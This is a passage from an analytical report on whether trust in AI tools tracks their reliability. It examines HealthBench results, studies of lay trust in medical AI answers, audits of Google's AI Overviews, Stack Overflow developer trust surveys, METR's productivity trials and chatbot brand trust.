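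A good grader can't fix a badly written criterion, though. Synduct's assistant recommended factor replacement but gave no dose, so it earned no points on a criterion that required both. If the criterion had been split into two worth four points each, the assistant would have earned four. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) split bundled criteria like this one on HealthBench Professional, a later version based on clinicians' work, and regraded the same answers. Scores on the affected conversations changed by up to 15.9 percentage points. The ranking of the six models tested stayed the same, so bundling matters more for interpreting a model's score than for comparing models.

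### How the scores moved

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported large gains on HealthBench, along with error rates for hard conversations and for urgent ones. OpenAI didn't specify in its charts whether these rates are shares of answers or of grading criteria.

| | GPT-4o | o1 | o3 | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench score | 32.0 | 41.8 | 59.8 | 54.3 | 67.2 |
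| Score on the hardest 1,000 conversations | 0.0 | 7.9 | 31.6 | 25.5 | 46.2 |
| Error rate, hard conversations | 15.8% | 11.1% | 12.9% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Error rate, urgent conversations | 20.6% | 18.5% | 3.4% | 1.8% | 0.4% |

o3 had a higher overall score than gpt-5-main, but its error rate on hard conversations was more than three times as high. gpt-5-main was probably safer for a patient who can't check the facts.

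GPT-4o was the model most people got in ChatGPT until August 2025, so much of the growth in health use that KFF recorded began while the usual model was making errors in about a fifth of OpenAI's urgent test. Users could not easily have known this. The products were much better by the time of KFF's and Pew's polls in 2026, but none of the pollsters asked whether the improvement had attracted users.

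Progress on the original HealthBench has since slowed. After adjusting for length, OpenAI reports scores of 56.5 for GPT-5.5, 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 58.3 for GPT-6 Astra. About a year earlier, it had reported 57.7 for GPT-5 on the same kind of adjusted scale. OpenAI thinks the benchmark is near its noise ceiling, where further differences reflect flaws in the rubrics and grading more than better answers. On HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI now recommends, the same three models scored 51.8, 60.5 and 64.7.

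### Whether lay people can spot bad advice

A chatbot's reliability would matter less if patients could recognise bad advice. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether they could, using 150 real questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients. GPT-3 answered each question, and four doctors rated the accuracy of the answers. Of the answers, 56% counted as high accuracy and 44% as low.

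In one of the experiments, 96 people read answers from GPT-3 and from HealthTap's doctors without knowing which were which.

| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Inclination to follow the advice, out of 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants rated the more accurate AI answers slightly higher than the less accurate ones. If people judged all 150 AI answers at these rates and discarded the ones they thought invalid, the share of low-accuracy answers would fall only from 44% to about 42%.

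Another group guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were about equally confident in their right and wrong guesses.

Shekar and colleagues then tested whether the stated source changes trust in identical text. They showed a third group of 100 people the answers, randomly labelled as coming from a doctor, AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. People trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they were labelled "doctor", but the label made no clear difference to trust in the low-accuracy ones.

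The 44% figure calls for some caution because an answer could count as low accuracy if three of the four doctors rated it "maybe" accurate and the fourth said yes. Some of these answers were therefore doubtful rather than false. The doctors also knew that they were grading an AI. Other doctors who graded the same material without knowing who had written it found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and those of HealthTap's doctors, but doctors who could see the source rated the AI's answers much lower. Some answers may therefore have been classed as low accuracy because an AI wrote them, which would make participants look worse at judging than they were.

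GPT-3 was also an old model by 2024, and the participants, mostly aged 18 to 49, were only imagining themselves as patients. Newer chatbots make fewer mistakes, but people aren't necessarily better at recognising the ones that remain. In KFF's poll of May 2026, 56% of adults were confident they could tell true health information from false when it came from AI, as were 69% of those who used AI at least monthly. In 2024, by contrast, KFF found that 56% were not confident they could tell true from false in chatbots' answers generally. The questions differ slightly, and neither poll tested whether confident people were better judges.

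### Old models and fair comparisons

Better medical knowledge alone would have changed little in the Oxford trial, because its models already identified a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had all the details. Those models are now out of date. GPT-4o scored 32 on HealthBench, and gpt-5-thinking scored more than twice as much. But to help patients more, a newer model would need to ask for the details they leave out and give advice clear enough to follow. It could also judge better how urgent a problem is, which the old models did poorly.

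There are signs of progress on these skills. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test in which doctors answered representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access, but without AI. Other doctors rated the answers of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, above those the first group wrote. They also found that the model missed warning signs or failed to ask for necessary information less often than the first group did. Over two months, the share of ChatGPT's health replies with a flagged factual problem fell by 71%, though OpenAI gives neither the starting nor the final rate.

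These results measure how doctors rated the quality of written replies. They don't measure what patients understood or did next, and the Oxford participants lost much of the benefit at that stage. The comparison also puts doctors at a disadvantage, because in a clinic they can examine the patient and keep asking questions.

Another reply is that chatbots should be compared with what people would otherwise use. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI, and many of them aren't choosing between it and a doctor. This is a good objection to comparing chatbots with doctors, but the control group in the Oxford trial used ordinary sources such as web searches and still did better at identifying conditions. The case for chatbots would be stronger for people with poor access to both doctors and good information, or for tasks such as explaining a test result,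 where there is no condition to identify, but the trial covered neither.

### Tests and trials in 2026

The newer ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for health questions, has also misjudged urgency. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for advice on when to seek care, cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which the product recommended less urgent care than necessary in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and more than necessary in 64.8% of cases that people could safely manage at home. The cases were written descriptions, so incomplete messages from anxious users can't explain the errors. These rates are far higher than gpt-5-thinking's 0.4% error rate on OpenAI's urgent conversations. The difference may arise because OpenAI's rubric accepts any answer that clearly advises medical help, whereas this study required the right level of urgency.

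*CARE-Bench* also gives an example of medically relevant advice that was hard to use. In May 2026, a ChatGPT-5.5 model gave a long answer to a message about dizziness. It needed more information from the user but asked for it only at the end, where someone who was dizzy at the time could easily miss it.

One remedy is to have the chatbot lead the conversation. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, with people who wanted to prepare for a medical appointment. Some used a plain chatbot, and others used an agent that gathered details about their health, explained what to expect and helped them list questions. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their instructions. The analysis covers 802 adults and 866 conversations.

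| | Structured agent | Plain chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians rated every step comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Clinicians rated it well matched to the patient's situation | 98.9% | 90.4% |
| Patients felt prepared for the visit | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Patients felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Patients were satisfied with the tool | 74.0% | 62.0% |

The instructions made a clear difference without any change in the model's medical knowledge. This supports the view that a better conversation could recover some of what the Oxford participants lost. However, every group used AI, so the trial can't show whether any chatbot is better than a web search or a list of questions on paper. It also didn't test whether patients reached the right conclusion about their health.

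Many people also dropped out. Google randomly assigned 5,960 people, but only 1,656 started a conversation, and the analysis included 802 after exclusions, or 13% of those assigned. Patients completed the survey after 460 of the 866 conversations, and only 95 conversations have a follow-up response two weeks later. People who found the tool useful were probably more likely to reply, which would inflate the ratings in both groups but not necessarily create the difference between them.

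Clinicians' ratings of a conversation did not correlate significantly with the patient's own. Tan and colleagues take this to mean that the two ratings capture different aspects of quality, which is reasonable, since a patient knows best whether they feel prepared. But it also means a patient's satisfaction was a poor guide to what a clinician would think of the advice. In KFF's March poll, 92% of people who had asked AI about their physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers.

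## AI summaries in search, which people met by default

Google often places a short AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its ordinary search results. A version of Gemini writes the summary from pages that Google's search system finds. Someone who searches Google for a symptom may read a language model's answer without choosing to, unlike someone who asks ChatGPT. AI Overviews are therefore a test of whether convenience alone can spread AI answers, even among people who don't trust them.

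### How the summaries reached everyone

Google first offered the summaries in May 2023 to people who signed up for an experiment, and began testing them more widely in March 2024, according to Tech Edition's *Google unveils AI overviews in the US*. Reid (2024), Google's head of search, announced in *Generative AI in Search* on 14 May 2024 that everyone in the United States would get them. Reid expected them to reach hundreds of millions of people that week and over a billion by the end of the year. By mid-2025 they had more than two billion monthly users in over 200 countries (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*).

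Users can't turn the summaries off. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, calls them a core feature of its search engine. A "Web" filter hides them, but people can select it only after searching. Reid reported that people in the experiment searched more and were more satisfied with their results, but they had volunteered and so probably liked the idea more than most.

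Within days of the launch, users were sharing absurd answers. When someone asked how many rocks to eat, Google's summary drew on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Another summary, based on a forum post, suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google replied in a blog post, *AI Overviews*, that many of the screenshots were fake, but admitted that some errors were real. It blamed them on questions that few people had asked before, jokes that its system treated as fact and, in a few cases, misread web pages. It made more than a dozen changes, including showing fewer summaries for nonsensical questions and relying less on satire and forum posts.

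Google also argued that the summaries generally don't hallucinate as other AI products do, because they contain only information that top web results support. But the answer about rocks matched its source and was still wrong. Google said the summaries were about as accurate as its featured snippets, which are passages copied from a web page, but gave no accuracy rate for either. It did report policy violations, meaning harmful or obscene content, on fewer than one in seven million queries with a summary, but that rate doesn't include mistakes.

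AI search summaries were still weak on rare questions in 2026. The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain published a blog post about winning a hot-dog-eating contest that never took place. A day later, Google's summary listed him first among technology journalists known for eating hot dogs.

### Who saw the summaries, and who trusted them

For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, the polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US between 5 June and 15 July 2025. YouGov filled quotas for age, gender, region and political leaning from an online panel that people join by choice. The institute treats differences of two points or less as meaningless.

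Across the six countries, 54% of respondents had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the past week, while 34% had used a standalone AI tool such as ChatGPT. Another 19% didn't know whether they had seen an AI search answer, so some people evidently can't tell them from other search results.

Google had not launched the summaries in France, where only 29% of respondents had seen an AI answer, compared with an average of about 59% in the other five countries. The French 29% may have used other search engines with AI answers, or mistaken something else for one. Data from one country can't prove that the missing feature caused the 30-point gap, but French attitudes are a less likely explanation.

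Half of the people who had seen AI answers in search trusted them, and between a quarter and a third were neutral. Those who trusted them made up about 27% of all respondents, close to the 29% who trusted ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot. The search answers therefore weren't clearly more trusted than ChatGPT. The 50% figure can't be compared directly with the 29% because it covers only people who had seen the answers.

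When the institute asked people to explain their trust in their own words, many mentioned speed and convenience. One wrote that the answer is "usually close to what I'm looking for". Others thought AI must know more because it draws on so much information. Neither speed nor the amount of information is strong evidence of accuracy, since wrong answers can be just as fast and a model trained on millions of pages can still misread the few it cites. Some respondents said they checked answers about health or politics elsewhere. The institute didn't publish counts for any of these responses.

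### What people say they click, and what they click

A reader can check a summary by following its links. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 33% of those who had seen AI answers said they always or often did so, 37% said sometimes, and 28% rarely or never. Among people who trusted the answers, 46% clicked always or often, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. One would expect the opposite if people clicked mainly to check doubtful claims. The institute suggests that people use the links to read more, or that they come to trust the answers after seeing that the sources agree. People who distrust the summaries may also skip them, including the links.

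Browsing records give a very different picture of how often people click. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed 68,879 different Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 American adults who had installed a tracking app. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary when Pew repeated them in April, so some results may differ from what people saw.

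| What people did next | Page with a summary | Page without |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The Reuters Institute's survey is hard to reconcile with these records, although the institute considers them broadly consistent. If the 33% who say they click "always or often" in fact followed a link only one time in four, and nobody else ever did, people would still click on about 8% of summaries, eight times the rate Pew recorded. Pew counted only the first three sources in each summary, and its panel was American, but neither is likely to explain so large a difference. Most people probably overestimate how often they click through.

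The lower click rate doesn't by itself show that summaries stop people from clicking. Google shows summaries more often for questions, and people who ask a question may want only a short answer. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) later analyzed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. They found that the difference remained after they accounted for the wording of the search and each person's habits, but they don't claim that summaries caused it.

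In *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen gave more than 1,000 volunteers a browser extension that hid AI summaries in search results from a randomly chosen group for two weeks in early 2026. When a summary appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8%. PPC Land reports that searches ending without any click rose by 34.5%, and that all the participants used Chrome on a desktop computer. People on phones may behave differently.

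### How often the answers are right

Oumi, a start-up that builds tools for checking AI output, ran the best-known accuracy test at the request of the New York Times. The newspaper's article, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that Oumi put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the summaries from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. When Google tested Gemini 3 without search, the model answered 28% of such questions incorrectly, so access to search results seems to prevent most of its errors.

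Oumi had GPT-5 compare each summary with the reference answer. GPT-5 checked only the fact that the question asked for, so a summary could be marked correct and still contain a false statement about something else. Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and doesn't resemble real searches. Both points are fair, and everyday searches are probably easier. Oumi answered that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on Google's corrected version.

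The article estimates that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. This is too high even if the 9% error rate holds for ordinary searches, because the estimate applies that rate to all of Google's more than five trillion searches a year, as if each one produced a summary. If 18% of searches produce one, as in Pew's data, the figure is still about nine million an hour.

Some errors are easy to catch, as when Google's summary denied that there were credible reports of the wrestler Hulk Hogan's death, directly above a news headline about it. Other errors are harder to notice. When asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google gave 1987 instead of 1986. One of its three sources didn't mention the date, another was inexact, and the third, a Wikipedia page, gave both years.

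Hu and colleagues ran 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care, where wrong answers can do more harm, and graded the results almost entirely by hand. AI summaries appeared for 84% of the queries. When a summary and a featured snippet appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent 33% of the time, which makes Google's claim that they are equally accurate less reassuring. Only 11% of the summaries contained a medical safeguard, such as advice to see a doctor.

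### How far the cited pages support the answers

Google defends the summaries on the grounds that they link to sources, so auditors have also tested whether those sources support the summaries' claims. In Oumi's test, the share of correct answers with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56% even as accuracy improved, and only 39% of the later summaries were both correct and fully supported. Gemini 3 may add more from what it learned in training, which would make its answers more accurate but harder to check. But Oumi compared the claims only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, so a fact from elsewhere on the same page would have counted as unsupported.

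Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used a more generous standard in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. In March and April 2026 they ran 55,393 trending searches, of which 13.7% produced a summary. They had a language model split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the full text of every page the summary cited. In total, 11.0% of the claims were unsupported: no cited page mentioned 7.0%, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed about another 1.4%. For example, one summary described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, when its source described a flight around the Moon without entering orbit.

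Even the 11.0% may be too high, because the researchers couldn't read social media posts and videos, and weather pages had often changed by the time they collected them. If the uncollected social media pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

Xu and colleagues found that summaries contained 13 claims on average, and that 42% of summaries were fully supported. If unsupported claims were spread independently across summaries, only about 22% would have been fully supported, so the unsupported claims cluster in some summaries.

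*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found much worse results for health questions. In September 2026 the researchers entered 3,611 questions from OpenAI's HealthBench into Google. After correcting for their checking program's mistakes, they estimated that the cited pages supported 57% of the statements that had a citation. Of all statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation. One summary included advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended.

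| Audit | Questions | Where the auditors looked for support | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, February 2026 | Obscure facts | The linked passages | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | Trending searches | Any page the summary cited | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | Detailed health questions | The pages cited for the statement | 57% |

The audits used different questions and standards, so the table isn't evidence of a decline over 2026. Xu and colleagues found that 95% of claims on health topics were supported, but they had only 74 health summaries, all from trending searches. The HealthBench questions had a median length of 31 words and often described a personal situation, which few web pages address directly.

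Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the summaries against doctors' rubrics and found that well-supported summaries were no more accurate than poorly supported ones. The summaries earned 38% of the available points. They did much better on accuracy (54%) than on completeness (22%), partly because the search summaries were judged as medical advice. Where doctors had listed a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22% of the summaries made it. The summaries' overall score was a little above GPT-4o's on the full benchmark and far below gpt-5-thinking's, though the comparison is rough. People who read the summary at the top of the page probably got weaker health advice than a good chatbot could have given them.

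None of these audits tested whether people would have done better with ordinary results. The credibility of the cited pages doesn't settle the question either. Xu and colleagues found that pages cited in summaries came from more credible sites than the first page of results as a whole, but from slightly less credible sites than the top three results, which people are most likely to read.

### What default placement shows about convenience

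By February 2026, 60% of American adults said they read AI search summaries, 30% said they didn't, and 10% weren't sure, according to a Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues. In the same survey, 49% said they used chatbots, so at least 11% of adults read AI answers in search results but didn't use chatbots. Some of them may avoid chatbots because they doubt the answers.

Default placement also reduces the usual age differences in AI use. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 47% of people aged 18 to 24 had used ChatGPT in the past week, compared with 9% of those aged 55 and over. Copilot and Meta AI had no real age gap, probably because Microsoft and Meta build them into products that older people already use.

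But seeing a summary is weaker evidence of demand than opening a chatbot. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people who lost the summaries were no less satisfied with search than people who kept them, and Agarwal (2026) reports that they searched just as often. If they had valued the summaries highly, they should have been less satisfied or searched less. Two weeks may be too short for people to miss a feature, and a faster answer can be useful without making anyone noticeably happier. Still, the experiment suggests that many people read the summary because it is there, and then stop looking.

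Google decided who would see the summaries, so their reliability had little chance to influence use. The errors of May 2024 led Google to change its system, but people who were put off by them could only ignore the summaries, filter them out or switch search engines. Accuracy can still affect use by influencing when Google shows a summary. Google said in 2024 that it aimed to avoid summaries for hard news and had tightened its rules for health. In the 2026 audits, summaries appeared for only 7.5% of trending political searches but for 96% of the HealthBench questions. The HealthBench questions on the riskiest subjects were also the most likely to get a summary with no sources (18%, compared with 6% for the least risky).

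The spread of AI Overviews shows that convenience can bring AI answers to people who didn't ask for them and don't especially trust them. It is weaker evidence about why people use ChatGPT, since they had to visit a new website or install an app to try it.

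## Software developers, who can check the answers

Software developers can often test a chatbot's answer in seconds by running the code it wrote, so their trust should follow reliability more closely than that of people who ask about news or health.

Running the code catches only some mistakes, though. A chatbot's function for averaging customers' ratings, for example, may work for every product the developer tries but crash on one that nobody has rated. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) points out that a program that runs may not solve the right problem. To find such mistakes, developers have to read the code or write more tests, which takes up some of the time that AI was meant to save.

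### The Stack Overflow surveys

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, surveys developers every year and began asking about AI in 2023. The table draws on Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023), *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) and *Developer Survey 2025* (2025). Wright's *Developers* (2023) gives the 2023 figures for distrust and neutral answers. "AI tools" covers both chatbots and coding assistants. In 2023 the two most used were ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot.

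| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools for development | 44% | 62% | 79% |
| Trust the accuracy of their output | 42% | 43% | 33% |
| Neither trust nor distrust it | 31% | 27% | 22% |
| Distrust it | 27% | 30% | 46% |
| Who answered the trust question | People using AI tools or planning to | Current users | Users and non-users |

Stack Overflow announced the 2025 results under the headline *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). Some of its other publications give different numbers. The headline of its 2023 press release put trust at 48%, and *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) describes a fall from 40% to 29%, percentages that seem to include only people who "somewhat trust" the output.

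### How much of the fall came from a change in who answered

The last row of the table matters because the trust question appears to have gone to different groups in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, about 37,600 respondents used AI tools and 37,302 answered the trust question, so Stack Overflow evidently put it only to users. In 2025, 33,662 people answered the question about use and 33,244 answered the one about trust, so non-users must have answered both. Non-users were 21.5% of respondents that year, and people who avoid AI tools are more likely to distrust them.

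The published figures imply that trust in AI among users fell by between one and seven points from 2024 to 2025, compared with the ten points in the table. At most 42% of users trusted AI in 2025 (32.7 ÷ 0.785), a point less than in 2024, and the share was that high only if no non-users trusted it. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that 49% of daily users and 30% of weekly users trusted AI in the 2025 survey. Those two groups account for 28.4 of the 32.7 points, so at least 36% of all users trusted it.

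Distrust among users is harder to estimate. If every non-user distrusted AI tools, then 31% of users did too, almost the same share as in 2024. Some non-users were surely neutral, so distrust among users probably rose, but by less than the table suggests. Favourable views of AI tools fell from 72% to 60%, and the same change in who was asked could explain nearly all of the drop, because in 2024 Stack Overflow seems to have asked only people who used AI tools or planned to.

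The sample is also self-selected, and Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). The number of responses fell from about 90,000 in 2023 to 49,000 in 2025 and 31,000 in 2026. According to Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall*, people asked 78% fewer questions on the site in December 2025 than a year earlier, partly because they were asking AI instead. The developers happiest with AI may have stopped visiting, which would make the remaining respondents more sceptical. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in distrust of AI, because it sells its archive of human answers to AI companies as a way to improve trust.

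### "Almost right, but not quite"

In 2025, Stack Overflow asked people which problems they had encountered with AI tools. The most common, chosen by 66%, was solutions that are "almost right, but not quite". The extra time it takes to debug AI-generated code was second (45%), followed by losing confidence in one's own problem-solving (20%) and difficulty understanding why the code works (16%). Only 4% had encountered no problems. Since 24% of respondents said they didn't use AI tools regularly, as many as 86% of regular users could have encountered almost-right solutions.

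The 2024 survey asked instead about the challenges that respondents' companies or teams faced with AI tools. The most common was lack of trust in the output (66%), followed by AI's lack of context about the team's code (63%). The match with the other 66% figure is a coincidence, because the questions differ. Only 13% said AI tools created more work.

More developers looked to AI tools for productivity than for accuracy. When the 2024 survey asked users what they hoped to gain from the tools, 81% chose higher productivity and 30% chose more accurate code. A tool that is often slightly wrong can still save time if its mistakes are quick to fix.

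Not all developers check AI-generated code. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* reports on a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code review software, in which 96% of developers didn't fully trust such code to work correctly. Fewer than half said they reviewed it before committing it (adding it to the project's saved history). Even slight doubt counts as not fully trusting the code, and Sonar benefits from alarm about unchecked code. But effort is a believable reason for skipping review, since 38% said that reviewing AI's code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's. Developers who skip it, though able to do it, are in much the same position as the employees in the Melbourne–KPMG survey who relied on unchecked output.

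### How much the tools improved

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a common test of coding ability, made up of 2,294 real problems reported in open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved about 2% of them. OpenAI later had developers select 500 problems with clear descriptions and fair tests. On that easier set, its GPT-4o solved 33% in August 2024 and GPT-5 about 75% a year later.

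The rise from 2% to 75% overstates the models' own improvement. The problems changed, and later models worked inside software that let them search a project and run its tests, while Claude 2 had to answer from a few retrieved files. The projects are also public, so newer models may have seen solutions in training, which is partly why OpenAI stopped reporting the test in February 2026. Still, developers had far more capable tools in 2025 than in 2023.

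Developers' opinions of how well AI tools handle complex tasks barely changed between 2024 and 2025. In 2024, 36% of users rated their tools good or very good at such tasks, and 43% rated them bad or very poor. In 2025, the shares were 30% and 40%, but that year's questionnaire added an option for people who didn't know or didn't use AI for complex tasks. Excluding those people, the 2025 shares were 36% and 48%. Among professional developers, the survey answers show that 35% rated the tools good or very good in 2024 and 29% did in 2025. Stack Overflow's commentary mistakenly describes these as the shares who think AI struggles with complex tasks.

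### METR's trial of 2025

Developers can test whether code works, but they find it harder to tell whether AI saved them time. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this with 16 experienced developers between February and June 2025. They worked on large open-source projects that, according to Libnanews, they had known for five years on average.

The developers listed 246 real tasks from these projects, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. METR then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) give the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The last column applies these results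 to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

AI made the developers slower, but they finished the trial believing it had made them faster. Outside experts were further off, with economists having forecast a time saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. The trial had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

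The developers did notice errors. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, and spent time reviewing and correcting the ones they kept. But nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so they couldn't see how long it would have taken them alone. Waiting for an AI to write code may also feel easier than writing it, and people can mistake less effort for less time.

The participants knew their projects so well that an assistant could add little, and many hadn't used Cursor before. Libnanews describes three trials in more ordinary workplaces that gave a different result. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed American company gave a random selection of 4,867 developers access to GitHub Copilot, and those who used it completed an estimated 26% more tasks per week. The number of completed tasks doesn't measure the quality of the code, and the individual trials gave imprecise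 results. But METR's trial wasn't enough to conclude that AI slowed most developers down, even in early 2025.

### What METR found later

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

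METR thinks these estimates are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, and those are likely to be the tasks where AI saves the most time. Others declined to take part at all, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, and began redesigning the experiment.

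The slowdown result therefore applies to early-2025 tools used by experts on code they knew well. Developers' work has changed considerably since. Uber, for example, attributed more than 70% of its proposed code changes to AI agents in August 2026, according to Libnanews, though the changes vary in size and engineers still review some of them. The trial also found that developers can misjudge by a wide margin how much time a tool saves them, and this finding doesn't depend on the tool slowing them down.

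### Why trust didn't rise with ability

Adjusted for changes in who responded, trust among users fell by one to seven points between 2024 and 2025. Even a one-point fall is puzzling given how much the tools had improved.

Developers may have met more errors because they tried harder tasks as the tools improved. The flat ratings for complex tasks fit this explanation if developers also raised their standard for what counts as complex. Experienced developers, who probably get the hardest work, were also the most distrustful, with 21% highly distrusting AI's accuracy compared with 18% of those early in their careers. But in 2025, 76% of developers didn't plan to use AI for deploying and monitoring software, and 69% didn't plan to use it for project planning. Stack Overflow didn't record how hard people's tasks were, so its surveys can't test the explanation directly.

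Trust may also have fallen because employers required reluctant developers to start using AI. Users rose from 62% to 79% of respondents. If the earlier users' trust stayed at 43%, trust of 11% to 37% among the newcomers would explain the whole fall. Weekly users' trust, at 30%, is within that range. However, Stack Overflow interviewed different people each year and didn't ask in these surveys whether an employer had made them use AI. Newcomers can also be reluctant without being ordered to use it. One engineer told Business Insider, as quoted in Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026), that the pressure came from the industry and not from his manager.

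Many of the students who used GitHub Copilot for an extended project lost trust in it, though about as many gained trust. New users can't explain these losses, because each was a change in the same person's trust. The students had moved on to a larger task, so their loss of trust is easier to explain by the difficulty of that task than by reluctance to use the tool.

Expectations may also have risen faster than quality. In 2023, 77% of developers surveyed thought that AI would make writing code somewhat or very different within a year. In 2025, 52% said that AI had changed how they worked at least somewhat in the past year. Non-users answered the second question too, but even if everyone who reported a change was a user, only about 66% of users would have reported one. METR's trial supports this explanation less than it first seems to, because the developers didn't know they had expected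 too much. They forecast a time saving of 24% and afterwards thought they had saved 20%.

The surveys show that a change in who answered accounts for at least three of the ten points. They can't separate the effect of harder tasks from that of higher expectations, since both leave a developer less impressed by a better tool. Separating the two would require the same developers to judge answers to the same tasks in different years.

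### Trust in 2026

Stack Overflow changed its questions again in 2026 and now asks about using AI tools or agents "in your role at work". TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17% of respondents use none. The remaining 83% is slightly above the 2025 figure, but the wording is too different for a close comparison.

ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感* (2026) reports that nearly half of respondents to the new survey trust AI when they can verify its work, but only 6.6% trust it for important decisions. The old survey's single question about trust couldn't show this difference. A developer who accepts a short script after running it, but won't let AI choose how to store customers' passwords, could reasonably have given any answer. The new results are closer to calibrated trust than anything in the surveys of the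 general public, although nobody has checked whether developers trust AI with the right tasks.

Less experienced developers are more likely to think that AI's solutions are better than their own. *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (IT之家, 2026) reports that 60% of developers with one or two years' experience thought so, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. The figures come from a 2026 survey of 28,945 developers by JetBrains, which sells programming software. Beginners write worse code, so both groups may be right. But beginners are also less able to spot the errors in a solution that is almost right. The 58% of developers who told JetBrains that they now spend more time reviewing AI's output may be doing some of that checking for them.

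## Choice between chatbots: brand recognition against error rates

ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity all offer free versions, so anyone who wants fewer errors can switch in a minute. If people choose chatbots for reliability, the ones with the lowest error rates should have the most users, or at least be gaining them fastest.

### Trust among people who know the brand

In mid-2025, the Reuters Institute surveyed people in six countries about how much they trusted each of 13 AI tools. ChatGPT was the most trusted, at 29%, compared with 18% for Gemini and 12% each for Copilot and Meta AI, the assistant built into WhatsApp and Instagram.

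These percentages include people who had never heard of the product. Half of the respondents hadn't heard of Gemini and about two thirds hadn't heard of Copilot, which limits how many could say they trusted them. The last two columns below correct for this by dividing by the share who had heard of each brand. Net trust is the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it.

| | Trust it | Net trust | Have heard of it | Trust it, among those who have | Net trust, among those who have |
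|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29% | +12 | 73% | 40% | +16 |
| Gemini | 18% | +7 | 50% | 36% | +14 |
| Copilot | 12% | +5 | 32% | 38% | +16 |
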